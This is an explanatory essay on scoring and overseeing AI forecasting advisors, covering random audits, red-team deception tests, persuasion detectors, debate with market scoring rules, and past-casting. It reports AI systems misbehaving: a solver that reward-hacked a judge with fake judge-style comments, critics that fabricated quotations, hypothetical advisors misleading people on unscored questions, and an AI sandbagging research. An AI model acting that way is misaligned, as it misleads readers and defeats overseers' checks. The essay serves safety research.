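### Readers who defer and questions nobody scores

An advisor whose readers copy its figure has no reason to explain anything, and readers used to copying will also copy its mistakes. One remedy is to ask the reader about a related event later, without any advice, and to reward the advisor for the reader's accuracy on that question too. A page that explains why talks at this port keep failing may help the reader forecast next year's dispute, or a similar one elsewhere, but the figure alone probably won't.

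Davidson suggests another way to keep people alert: occasionally slip in an AI that is trying to deceive them. People may stop checking an AI if they find it almost always truthful. In a forecasting study, a deliberately misleading advisor could write a small share of the pages, and readers who resist it could earn a bonus. The organisers would need to warn people in general terms beforehand and correct any false beliefs afterwards.

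Other false beliefs may never affect the score. A page that improves the strike forecast could leave the reader badly misinformed about the dockworkers' wages, or about whether a ban on strikes would work. The advisor's good record on strike forecasts might even make people more willing to accept what it says about the ban. An AI system with aims of its own could give accurate advice on the questions that are scored and mislead people about the rest.

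Random checks help if the advisor can't tell in advance which statements will be checked. The developer could choose them at random after the advice is written. Davidson estimates that thorough checks on 100 random cases would probably catch an AI that misleads people more than 1% of the time. At exactly 1%, the chance that the sample contains at least one misleading case is 63%. If the AI misleads people only 1,000 times in a million, the chance falls to 10%, and those 1,000 cases could be the ones that matter most. Random checks also can't cover questions that nobody can settle, and an advisor can easily tell a question of that kind, such as the port's prospects in 2045, from one that can be checked, such as whether there will be a strike in June.

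Finnveden proposes having people talk to the AI about a subject and then answer questions on related matters. If they consistently do worse than people who didn't talk to it, the AI may be misleading them. Nobody has to find a false sentence, so the test could detect an AI that misleads by what it leaves out, for example by never mentioning anything good about a particular group. Davidson concedes that his own method would miss this kind of bias, which shows up only in statistics over many replies. Finnveden also proposes having independent evaluators compare how an AI handles pairs of similar questions, where only one question in each pair touches on a subject it may have a reason to mislead people about, such as its developer's commercial interests.

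### Finding out which arguments mislead

Davidson's proposal to have AI systems argue for known truths and falsehoods starts from a distinction between *symmetric* persuasion techniques, which work nearly as well for false claims as for true ones, and *asymmetric* techniques, which work much better for true claims. If a type of argument moves readers 20 points towards true claims and 18 points towards false ones, the fact that it persuades them is little evidence that the claim is true. If the figures are 20 and 5, readers who respond to it will usually end up closer to the truth.

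In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements they can't already judge, both true and false, using manipulation if that works. A second AI, the "analyser", studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms people can understand and verify. The developers then train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise each technique.

The persuader then trains again, against people who have a detector's help. It has to find new techniques, which the detector learns in turn, and the cycle repeats until the persuader finds nothing new. Davidson expects that the persuader would end up using asymmetric techniques whenever its claim is true, because the detector recognises them as signs of truth. When the claim is false, it would have to imitate them well enough to fool the detector.

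Only the detectors and AI systems never trained to manipulate would be used. The detectors could warn readers, help people judge a debate in which an opposing AI exposes misleading advice, or adjust the reward during training. This would give a forecasting advisor a reason to prefer honest persuasion over equally effective dishonest persuasion, which the improvement reward alone does not provide.

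A detector's warning would often only raise the probability that a page is misleading. For example, it might flag an argument structure that deceptive AIs use three times as often as truthful ones in similar situations. If 10% of all pages are misleading, a page with this structure has a 25% chance of being misleading, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to reject the page.

The easy version of the experiment would use facts from science or history and ordinary online participants. Davidson thinks it would be more useful, though harder, to use the AI's actual supervisors and the kinds of statements it makes in its work, because some techniques may work only in that setting. For an advisor, resolved forecasting questions could supply such statements.

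He acknowledges several weaknesses. Experiments with people take a long time, and a developer with only a short lead over its competitors might not have time for them. Some techniques may be too specific to one situation to discover in advance, or too subtle for people to understand. An AI that knows the purpose of the research could deliberately perform badly at persuasion. He hopes the method might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise handle, but he doesn't expect it to work on AI far beyond human intelligence.

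In the comments on Davidson's essay, Roger Dearnaley objects that the research would produce a manual for manipulating people, which criminals and autocrats could use before everyone else had learned to resist the techniques. He compares the research to making viruses more dangerous to study them. Davidson's essay also lists leaks as a risk. The objection is stronger if the techniques are new, since a list of familiar fallacies would do little harm, though it would also offer less protection.

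In 2024, Finnveden pointed to an evaluation called "web of lies" in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than false ones. This suggests that some persuasion techniques work better for true claims, and that AI systems already used some of these techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The two findings are compatible because an AI can use false details to argue for a true conclusion.

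### Red-team tests of forecasting advice

Finnveden's own test applies the idea to forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead, his middle range. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and the researchers would see whether people notice or "get tricked into believing terrible forecasts".

Finnveden concludes that if people fail the test, developers should assume that an AI with hidden aims could mislead them about both the coming year and the distant future. He thinks the AI could probably mislead people about the short term in rare, high-stakes situations that it can recognise, even though short-term forecasts can be checked against many outcomes.

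The test could give readers pages from either an honest advisor or the red team, without saying which, and compare their forecasts with those of people who got no advice. Readers would also say whether they found the page misleading. Crude deception would show up quickly. Suppose the true chance is 70%. If the red team moves readers from 40% to 20%, about five independent questions are enough for the average harm to reach two standard errors. If it moves better-informed readers from 65% to 62%, about 200 questions are needed. A short test could therefore miss the subtle deception it is meant to find.

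The closest thing to such a test so far is the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, where even people using the poor assistant forecast better than the control group. But that assistant only reasoned badly, and nobody had optimised it to make people's forecasts worse.

Even a good result against a red team wouldn't show that an ordinary advisor is safe, because deliberate deception may look different from the kind that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In earlier work, such a probe had identified flawed code almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write it. The probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. A developer would therefore also have to test the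 finished advisor on real readers and measure how far they follow its advice when doing so would make their forecasts worse.

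## Can debating AIs be scored against outcomes that come later?

A second AI that answers the advisor could also protect readers from misleading pages. This is the idea behind *debate*, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. The judge may know far less about the subject than the debaters, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to decide which has the better case.

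In the dockworkers' case, one debater would argue that a strike is coming and the other that it isn't. If the judge ends at a 55% chance of a strike, the first debater typically gets a reward of 0.55 and the second 0.45. Training can use these rewards as soon as the judge answers in May, because they don't depend on whether the dockworkers strike in June. So ordinary debate still rewards persuasion, with the opponent as the main safeguard. The debater arguing for a strike also gets the highest reward when the judge says 100%, even if its own evidence points to 70%, and the judge has to work out the 70% from two one-sided cases.

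A developer could use outcomes in this scheme in three ways. The first is to reward the debaters according to how each turn changed the judge's accuracy. The second is to leave the debaters' rewards unchanged and train only the judge on resolved questions. The third, and most modest, is to keep outcomes out of training and use resolved questions only to test whether judges forecast better after a debate.

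### Paying for each turn

Suppose the judge starts at 40% and moves to 60% after the first debater's page about the contract and the failed talks. The second debater replies that the union's strike fund is almost empty, and the judge falls back to 55%. Then the dockworkers go on strike. The judge's Brier score goes from 0.36 to 0.16 to 0.2025, so the first turn earns 0.20 and the second loses 0.0425. Together they earn 0.1575, which equals the improvement reward for a judge who moves from 40% to 55%.

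The second debater could have argued well and still lost points. If the true chance of a strike was 55%, it loses 0.0425 when there is a strike and gains 0.0575 when there isn't, for an average gain of 0.0025. If the true chance was 70%, it loses an average of 0.0125 for the same turn. It takes about 1,600 independent questions for an average gain of 0.0025 to reach two standard errors.

This way of paying is a *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets. In the version that Hanson (2007) sets out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one, and receives

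S(new forecast) − S(previous forecast),

where S is any proper score for which higher is better, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. When all the payments are added up, every forecast in the middle cancels, and only the last score minus the first remains. A hundred participants therefore cost the sponsor no more than one person who makes the same final forecast. Someone who agrees with the current forecast can leave it alone and earn nothing, and someone who disagrees expects to profit by stating their true belief.

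Hanson's rule removes the need to assign sides in a debate. If both debaters think the chance is 70%, both have the highest expected reward when the judge ends up at 70%. A spurious objection that pulls the judge away from 70% loses points on average, whereas ordinary debate rewards any objection that persuades the judge. The rule also discourages collusion. In ordinary debate the two rewards always sum to 1, so misleading the judge together doesn't lower the debaters' combined reward. Under Hanson's rule, their combined reward falls whenever the judge becomes less accurate.

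But Hanson's traders enter their own forecasts, while a debater can only influence the judge's. This difference also limits what markets with AI traders can teach us about debate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market that uses the logarithmic rule. Every trader is the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and some are told to bet against the truth. Each trader picks an answer and a confidence level, and doesn't have to convince a judge.

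When debaters are scored on a judge's forecast, they again have an incentive to exaggerate. An opponent can correct some of this. If the first debater's exaggeration leaves the judge at 85% when the true chance is 70%, the second can earn an average reward of 0.0225 by bringing the judge back to 70%. But if a false "100%" moves a half-trusting judge to the right forecast, the second debater does best to keep quiet, because exposing the falsehood would make the forecast worse.

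### Speaking first and holding back

The payment for a piece of information depends on what the judge has already heard. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that under the log score, the expected payment for revealing information equals its conditional mutual information with the event, which is how much it reduces the remaining uncertainty about the event given everything revealed so far.

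Suppose the judge starts at 50% and each debater has a source inside the union. Each source is right about strikes 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under the Brier score, the debater who reports first earns 0.09 on average and the second earns 0.042, because the second report partly repeats the first. Such pieces of information are called *substitutes*. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of a result by Chen and colleagues that participants who hold substitutes do best to reveal them as soon as possible, which also suits the judge.

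Other pieces of information are worth more together. Suppose the dockworkers will strike only if the members vote for it and the mediator's talks fail, and each of these has an independent 50% chance. One debater knows how the vote went, and the other knows how the talks went. The first to speak earns 0.0625 on average and the second earns 0.125, so each would rather wait for the other. Such pieces of information are called *complements*, and participants who hold them do best to reveal them as late as possible. In earlier work, Kong and Schoenebeck found that even a single bit of information can be partly a substitute and partly a complement, so its owner would want to reveal part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

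Withholding information mostly delays its release. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that in equilibrium every trader reports truthfully at their last opportunity, since they have nothing left to wait for. A debate could still have several uninformative rounds before that, which would waste a human judge's time, and a judge who stopped early would miss the useful information.

A developer could give each debater a single turn and show the pages to different judges in different orders. In the example about the vote and the talks, each debater then earns an average of 0.094 over both orders, and neither gains from its page's position. This requires more judges, which is a small burden with a surrogate reader but a large one with people.

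A debate can stop too early even when nobody withholds anything on purpose. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, two people each toss a coin in private and forecast whether the coins landed differently. Each honestly forecasts 50%, so they agree at once, but they would know the answer for certain if they told each other how their coins landed. This is a reason to have debaters give evidence as well as probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck's main result is that this false consensus can't occur when the information consists of substitutes. In that case, once everyone roughly agrees, little useful information remains unshared. But a developer usually won't know in advance whether the debaters' information is of this kind.

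### Predicting what a person will end up believing

In *AI safety via market making*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed another way to combine debate with markets. His method never uses the outcome. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe at the end of a discussion. A second model, the trader, writes whatever argument will move that prediction furthest. The market maker makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The developer then discards the trader and keeps the market maker. If training has worked, the market maker can immediately report what the person would think after seeing all the relevant arguments.

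For the dockworkers, the market maker's predictions might go from 40% to 60% to 55% and settle at 58%. The developer trains the market maker on how close each prediction came to the person's final belief. If the developer used the recorded outcome instead, the market maker would just be an AI that forecasts directly. Like asking people for ratings, training without the outcome requires no waiting and works on any subject.

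Another difference from Hanson's rule is that the trader is rewarded for moving the judge's probability in any direction. A trader that plans ahead could therefore earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger traces this problem to an earlier proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", in which a liar earns money whenever their information changes your mind. If the reward were the distance moved, a trader could take the judge from 40% to 60% and back and earn 0.40 for no net change, whereas Hanson's rule would give it nothing. Hubinger's solution is to make the trader *myopic*, so that it tries to maximise only the reward for its current argument. He suspects that myopia is easier to check than whether a debater is thinking beyond the current debate, but it remains an unsolved problem.

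The main objection is that a belief can be settled but still false. In the discussion under the proposal, Hubinger accepts that some wrong arguments may be more convincing than any correct one, "even after the human is exposed to all possible counterarguments". He thinks his method probably handles this better than debate because the trader can argue for any position, not just two. He doesn't hold this view strongly.

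The same discussion raises doubts about whether beliefs would settle at all, since for every answer, including the true one, there may be an argument that persuades people to abandon it. One commenter asks what the market maker would have told an educated person in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without reaching a stable answer, and a prediction of that person's view after a few dozen arguments might depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Another commenter describes a trader whose first message persuades the person to ignore everything that follows, so the belief stops changing immediately but for the wrong reason.

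A developer could check how serious these problems are by running the procedure on several hundred forecasting questions that have since resolved and comparing the Brier scores of people's first and settled beliefs. If the settled beliefs score worse, the arguments are leading people to stable mistakes. The existing experiment, reported in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), doesn't show whether this happens. It tried market making with language models on yes-or-no tasks whose answers were already known. The same model played both roles in each trial, and the evaluation assumed good faith, so it didn't examine what happens when the trader deceives.

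### Debate training in reading and mathematics

Early attempts to train AI systems as debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of a small Llama 3 model defended the right answer, and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted, with genuine quotations marked. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side.

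After training, the judge was right about 4 percentage points more often. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, the judge did not become more accurate as the model became more persuasive. The opponent's rebuttals may not be the main reason for the difference. They also had the judge read one-sided cases for both answers, written by models that never saw each other's arguments, and this closed most of the gap between debate and a lone persuader. However, accuracy kept rising with the models' skill only in debate.

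*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger test by Google DeepMind, which trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge provides the reward. The judge here was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. In the version with debate, one copy of the model wrote a solution, another wrote a critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

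Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, the solver was inserting comments made to look like the judge's in about 90% of cases. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

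Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain of only two points less important than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. This stability is especially valuable in forecasting, because a developer whose questions take months to resolve wouldn't notice a collapse until long after it began.

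The critics behaved worse than the solvers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes critiques full of bold text and capitals that demanded a verdict against the solution, citing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept out some useful explanations. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal by the solver partly made up for the weaker judge.

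Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate much of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. A dishonest critic is a bigger problem for a forecasting advisor whose readers see both sides. Instructions alone are unlikely to help. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning. Hanson's rule would remove that incentive, at least where the judge takes the arguments at face value.

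### Training the judge on outcomes

If outcomes determine the debaters' rewards, the developer can't reward a training debate until its question resolves. Using outcomes to train only the judge shortens the wait. The developer collects debates on questions that have since resolved, trains a judge to give accurate probabilities after reading the debates, and then uses this judge to reward debaters on new questions immediately.

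In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared these two uses of the truth by holding the solutions fixed and training the critic on the correct answers. When the critic was rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When it was rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. This second setup is the closest thing to a test of rewarding a debater for the judge's accuracy, but its correct answers were available immediately, and forecasting outcomes would be even noisier.

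This suggests that a limited supply of resolved questions may be more useful for training the judge. However, the model that learned to give good verdicts was the stronger of the two, and a weak judge might learn less from the same data.

Judges seem to need some training. Before training, the judge used by Arnesen and colleagues gave overconfident probabilities and sided with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader was defending the right answer only half the time. They improved it by training it on people's verdicts on earlier debates. Resolved forecasting questions could supply similar training data, with the actual outcome in place of a person's verdict. A judge might then learn, for example, that anonymous reports of an imminent strike are usually wrong.

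The debaters may learn to exploit this judge, just as an advisor may exploit a surrogate reader. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward eventually finds its flaws, however intelligent that source is. Retraining the judge on recent debates would help, but the questions in those debates have to resolve first, which brings back some of the delay.

### Trying debate on real forecasts

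Testing the debate format is simpler, because it needs only questions with known outcomes and a record of what judges thought before and after each debate. In the closest experiments so far, AI systems discussed real events with each other, without a judge, opposing sides or training.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had three models separately forecast 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament, then read each other's forecasts and reasons and revise their own. The table shows the log loss of the group's median forecast. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

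| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

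Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of identical models did not improve. The evidence is weaker than the first p-value suggests, because Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The usual correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and none of the four results would pass. The second row shows a slightly larger gain, but results varied so much between questions that a gain of that size would need about 460 questions to reach two standard errors. The background information also didn't make the models' separate forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment can't show whether conferring helps models pool information.

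In a second experiment, the results could not have leaked because the models made each forecast before that round of the tournament began. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) had three small models from different companies forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup. The models exchanged messages of about seven words, for up to ten rounds of chat, until they agreed on a team and a probability. Their agreed forecasts had a lower Brier score than the average of their separate forecasts. Forty-four results from one tournament is a small sample, but the same method also helped with estimating quantities and reviewing papers. In those tasks, too, copies of a single model gained nothing from talking.

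If that pattern holds, a developer should build the two debaters from different models. Using different models may matter less when the debaters have opposing roles, since Kenton and colleagues' critic helped even though it was the same model as the solver. Merely putting forecasters in contact seems to do little for accuracy. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents that could see the crowd's combined forecast were slightly more accurate than agents working alone, but they were already more accurate before any contact.

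Debate results from reading and mathematics may not carry over to forecasts. A wrong solution usually contains a wrong step, and a short story usually contains the passage that settles the question, so a good critic has something specific to point to. But a 70% forecast of a strike within a month can be well reasoned even if no strike happens. The evidence that debate helps is also weakest when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, notes that most of the good results came from a single kind of reading task and that earlier DeepMind tests found no benefit on exam questions with no text to quote from. A forecasting debate resembles the reading task if the debaters have found reports that the judge hasn't seen, but it resembles the exam questions if everyone is reasoning from the same news.

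Measures of success also differ. Arnesen and colleagues counted the judge as correct whenever it gave the right answer a probability above 50%. Suppose a strike at another port has a true chance of 5%, and the judge starts with that estimate. Reading two equally polished pages, one arguing each side, could raise its estimate to 20%. The judge would still expect no strike, so its accuracy by this measure would not change, but its expected Brier score would worsen by 0.0225. Debate may be particularly prone to this error because it gives an unlikely event as much space as a likely one.

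Debaters can also mislead human judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous wording or arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. Forecasts can easily be ambiguous. For example, "tensions at the port are likely to escalate" is consistent with both a strike and a settlement. AISI wants more tests with people, including tests of cross-examination, in which a debater has to answer questions about what its earlier statements meant.

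A test on forecasts could divide readers into four groups. The first would read a single advisor's page, the second a page for each side with no rebuttals, and the third the full debate, while the fourth would get no advice. All four groups would forecast the same few hundred unresolved questions before and after reading. The second group is essential because Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit may come from hearing both sides, which takes fewer resources than training AI systems to debate.

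## What can be done when the answer comes years later or never?

An advisor that helps people forecast in May whether there will be a strike in June gets its reward within weeks. But the shipping manager may care more about whether the port will still be the region's largest in 2036, which nobody can settle for ten years. Some questions never resolve, such as whether a ban on strikes would be just.

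### What delay does to training

Reinforcement learning works best while the model might still write something similar to the text that earned the reward. Suppose an advisor writes a 500-word page, and by the time the reward arrives, other training has made each word 1% less likely on average. The whole page is then about 150 times less likely, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. A developer can correct for this by shrinking the reward by the same factor, but that leaves the model very little to learn from. If the wait lasts years, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

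*FutureWorld* keeps the delay to about a day by having the model forecast events due to resolve the next day. The model makes its forecasts at 20:00, and the system stores each one with the searches that led to it. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and trains the model. On this timetable, the model is updated once between making a forecast and receiving the reward for it. Even with a one-day delay, the system couldn't find an answer in time for about 36% of the questions, because sources published late or organisers postponed events. It discarded those questions, and the paper lists longer delays as an open limitation.

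Many developers would instead grade long-range answers immediately. Arun describes what this could lead to in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He imagines a model called Requiem that, in August 2032, makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. When someone asks it about the November election, its answer is more polished than its short-range forecasts, but events soon contradict it, even on points Requiem should have got right. During training, only forecasts that resolved within about a month could be scored against outcomes, so a reward model judged longer-range answers on the spot. Requiem could have forecast the election well, but it had learned to make long-range answers look good.

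The story is fiction, but the raters in Karvetski and colleagues' study preferred longer explanations regardless of accuracy, and they could easily have taught a model the same habit.

### Generating questions that resolve soon

A developer can avoid most of the wait by training on questions that resolve soon, if it has enough of them. People write forecasting questions slowly, so several teams have used language models to generate them from the news.

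*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* started with about 248,000 articles and used a model to write three questions about each. One question produced this way asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the 745,000 training questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Further filters left 52,183. More than 40% of the questions selected during filtering contained the answer in their own text, so the second model rewrote them.

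This filtering mattered more than the number of questions. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to find the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses later events as training labels, since every forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. The system freezes a collection of news articles at a certain date and writes a yes/no question about something that should resolve later. The model being trained is given only articles from before that date and makes four forecasts. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later sources and determines the outcome (its mistakes add noise to the reward). GRPO then compares the log scores of the four forecasts.

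The training set had 5,120 questions, with horizons from days to several weeks. The team tested the model on 500 later questions from the same system and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
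| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size. But the untrained model had barely done better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On the Metaculus questions, an average gap of 22 percentage points between confidence and actual frequency adds at least 0.047 to the Brier score (0.218 squared). Much of the 0.068 improvement may therefore come from learning to be less certain rather than from understanding events better. The researchers work for a company developing this method, and nobody independent appears to have repeated the test.

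Short-range questions help with a long-range one only if they are relevant to it. Forecasters can't build a track record on the arrival of AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because it happens only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, therefore recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with more weight given to the forecasters who do best.

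In their 2022 proposal on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest a way to choose such milestones. Forecasters estimate the probability of the distant event X twice, once supposing that an earlier event A happens and once supposing that it doesn't. The "evidence ratio" is then

|mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / average spread among forecasters.

Let X be the port losing its first place by 2036, and A a rival port opening a deep-water terminal by 2028. If forecasters put X at 50% on average with the terminal and 20% without it, and their estimates typically vary by 10 points in each case, the ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3, ignoring a small constant that the full formula adds to the denominator. If A were instead a particular team winning next year's baseball World Series, the ratio would be close to zero. A developer can use high ratios to identify the short-range questions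 that forecasters consider informative. But the forecasters may all be wrong about the connection, and in this case it would take until 2036 to find out.

### Past-casting and its leaks

The other way to avoid waiting is *past-casting*, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened, without knowing the results. It also works over long horizons. A developer can ask a model whose training data ends in 2022 about events in 2025 and score the answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* used past-casting, since every event had resolved before training began.

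In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden hopes that someone will train a capable model without any data from the last 3 years, or perhaps the last 30 or even 300. Researchers could then test which kinds of reasoning work for forecasts decades ahead. One approach is to train a model on data in date order and save copies along the way. The developer would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, without knowing whether the ordering makes the model worse. For the longest periods, too little old text exists, so other models would have to write most of the training data, and those models have been trained on recent data.

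Past-casting is worthless if the outcome leaks to the forecaster. *Forecast-Dojo* instructs its forecasters to answer "never from prior memory of how this event turned out", but the instruction doesn't remove any such memory from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several less obvious ways outcomes can leak.

A question's inclusion in a dataset can give away its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a developer uses this question in a 2025 test, the answer must be no, because a yes couldn't have resolved until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw. This flaw would also distort an advisor's training. If a developer collects questions about strikes "by 30 June" on 10 June and keeps only those that have resolved,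 all the answers will be yes. Developers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could already have verified any possible answer.

Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. *Pitfalls* estimates that over 90% of that dataset is too specific in this way, although the judgement is subjective. Simple classifiers could guess more than 80% of the answers.

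Search results also leak later information. Publishers update old pages without changing the date. One page dated 14 January 2024 mentions a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated articles can leak information through their ranking, because today's search engines rank results using data from later events. A search for "jan 6", restricted to the years before 2020, brings up articles about US politics, though the date only became associated with politics when a mob stormed the Capitol in 2021.

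The date when a model's knowledge ends is also uncertain. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. But when researchers told the model that its knowledge ran until November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This might have been a guess, since the press had discussed the meeting in October.

Developers can reduce most of these leaks, though the fixes have drawbacks. *Pitfalls* suggests treating a model's release date as the only safe cutoff and using search tools that contain no recent knowledge, though these tools usually find less. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* took its articles from fixed monthly archives and excluded everything from the last month before each question resolved. The articles still improved accuracy by 9% to 18%.

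Using past events to train an advisor raises a problem that doesn't arise for a model forecasting alone, because the advisor's human readers already know the past. Someone who remembers the dockworkers walking out can't honestly put the chance of a strike at 40%. If they report what they know, their forecast is already perfect before they read the advice, so the advice can't improve it. If they try to imagine not knowing, the score no longer measures what they learned from the advice. Faint memories could be worse, because the advisor can earn a reward by reviving them. For example, naming the union's leader might remind a reader of the strike and improve the forecast more than any argument about contracts.

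A developer could choose obscure events and exclude readers who recognise them, but readers don't always notice when they half remember one. Hiding the port's name and the year would help, though it would also remove facts that a reader would normally use.

A surrogate reader avoids the problem if its training data ends before the event. It would have to learn from forecasts that people made at the time, and old tournaments contain plenty of these. But those forecasters hadn't read an advisor's page, so the surrogate can't learn from their forecasts how people respond to advice. The developer could collect data on those responses using live questions, then use the surrogate on past ones. The developer would first need to check that people respond to advice about the distant future roughly as they do to advice about next month.

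### Recursive forecasting

Past-casting can't be used on a question about 2036. Recursive forecasting is meant for such questions, at least when they eventually resolve. It replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. Arun, who credits most of the ideas to a collaborator, Alex, presents it as a method for a model like Requiem, which can forecast well but only makes an effort if its reward arrives soon.

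| Date | What the model forecasts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September | Its answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | Its answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win the election | The result on 7 November |

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the polls will be good for a candidate. If they are, the model's October forecast of her chance of winning will be 70%, and otherwise it will be 35%. If the reward for the September forecast depends on its squared error against the October forecast, the best September forecast is the weighted average, 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 35% = 56%. This is also her true chance of winning, as far as anyone can tell in September. More generally, if each forecast equals the expected value of the next one, and the last forecast equals the true probability, then every forecast in the chain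 equals the true probability at the time.

Without the last step, the model could answer 90% every month and be scored as right each time. With it, the October model is rewarded for being accurate, so the September model is rewarded for predicting an accurate answer, and so on back to August. This assumes that the later model can recognise the same mistakes as the earlier one.

The proposal closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a model learns from its own later estimates. The standard rule is

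V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. There is no reward r along the way, the discount γ is 1, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. If α is 0.1 and the forecast rises from 50% in August to 60% in September, the rule moves the model's August estimate to 51%. Learning from the next forecast reduces noise as well as delay. In the polling example, the variance of the election result is 0.246, about eight times the October forecast's variance of 0.029.

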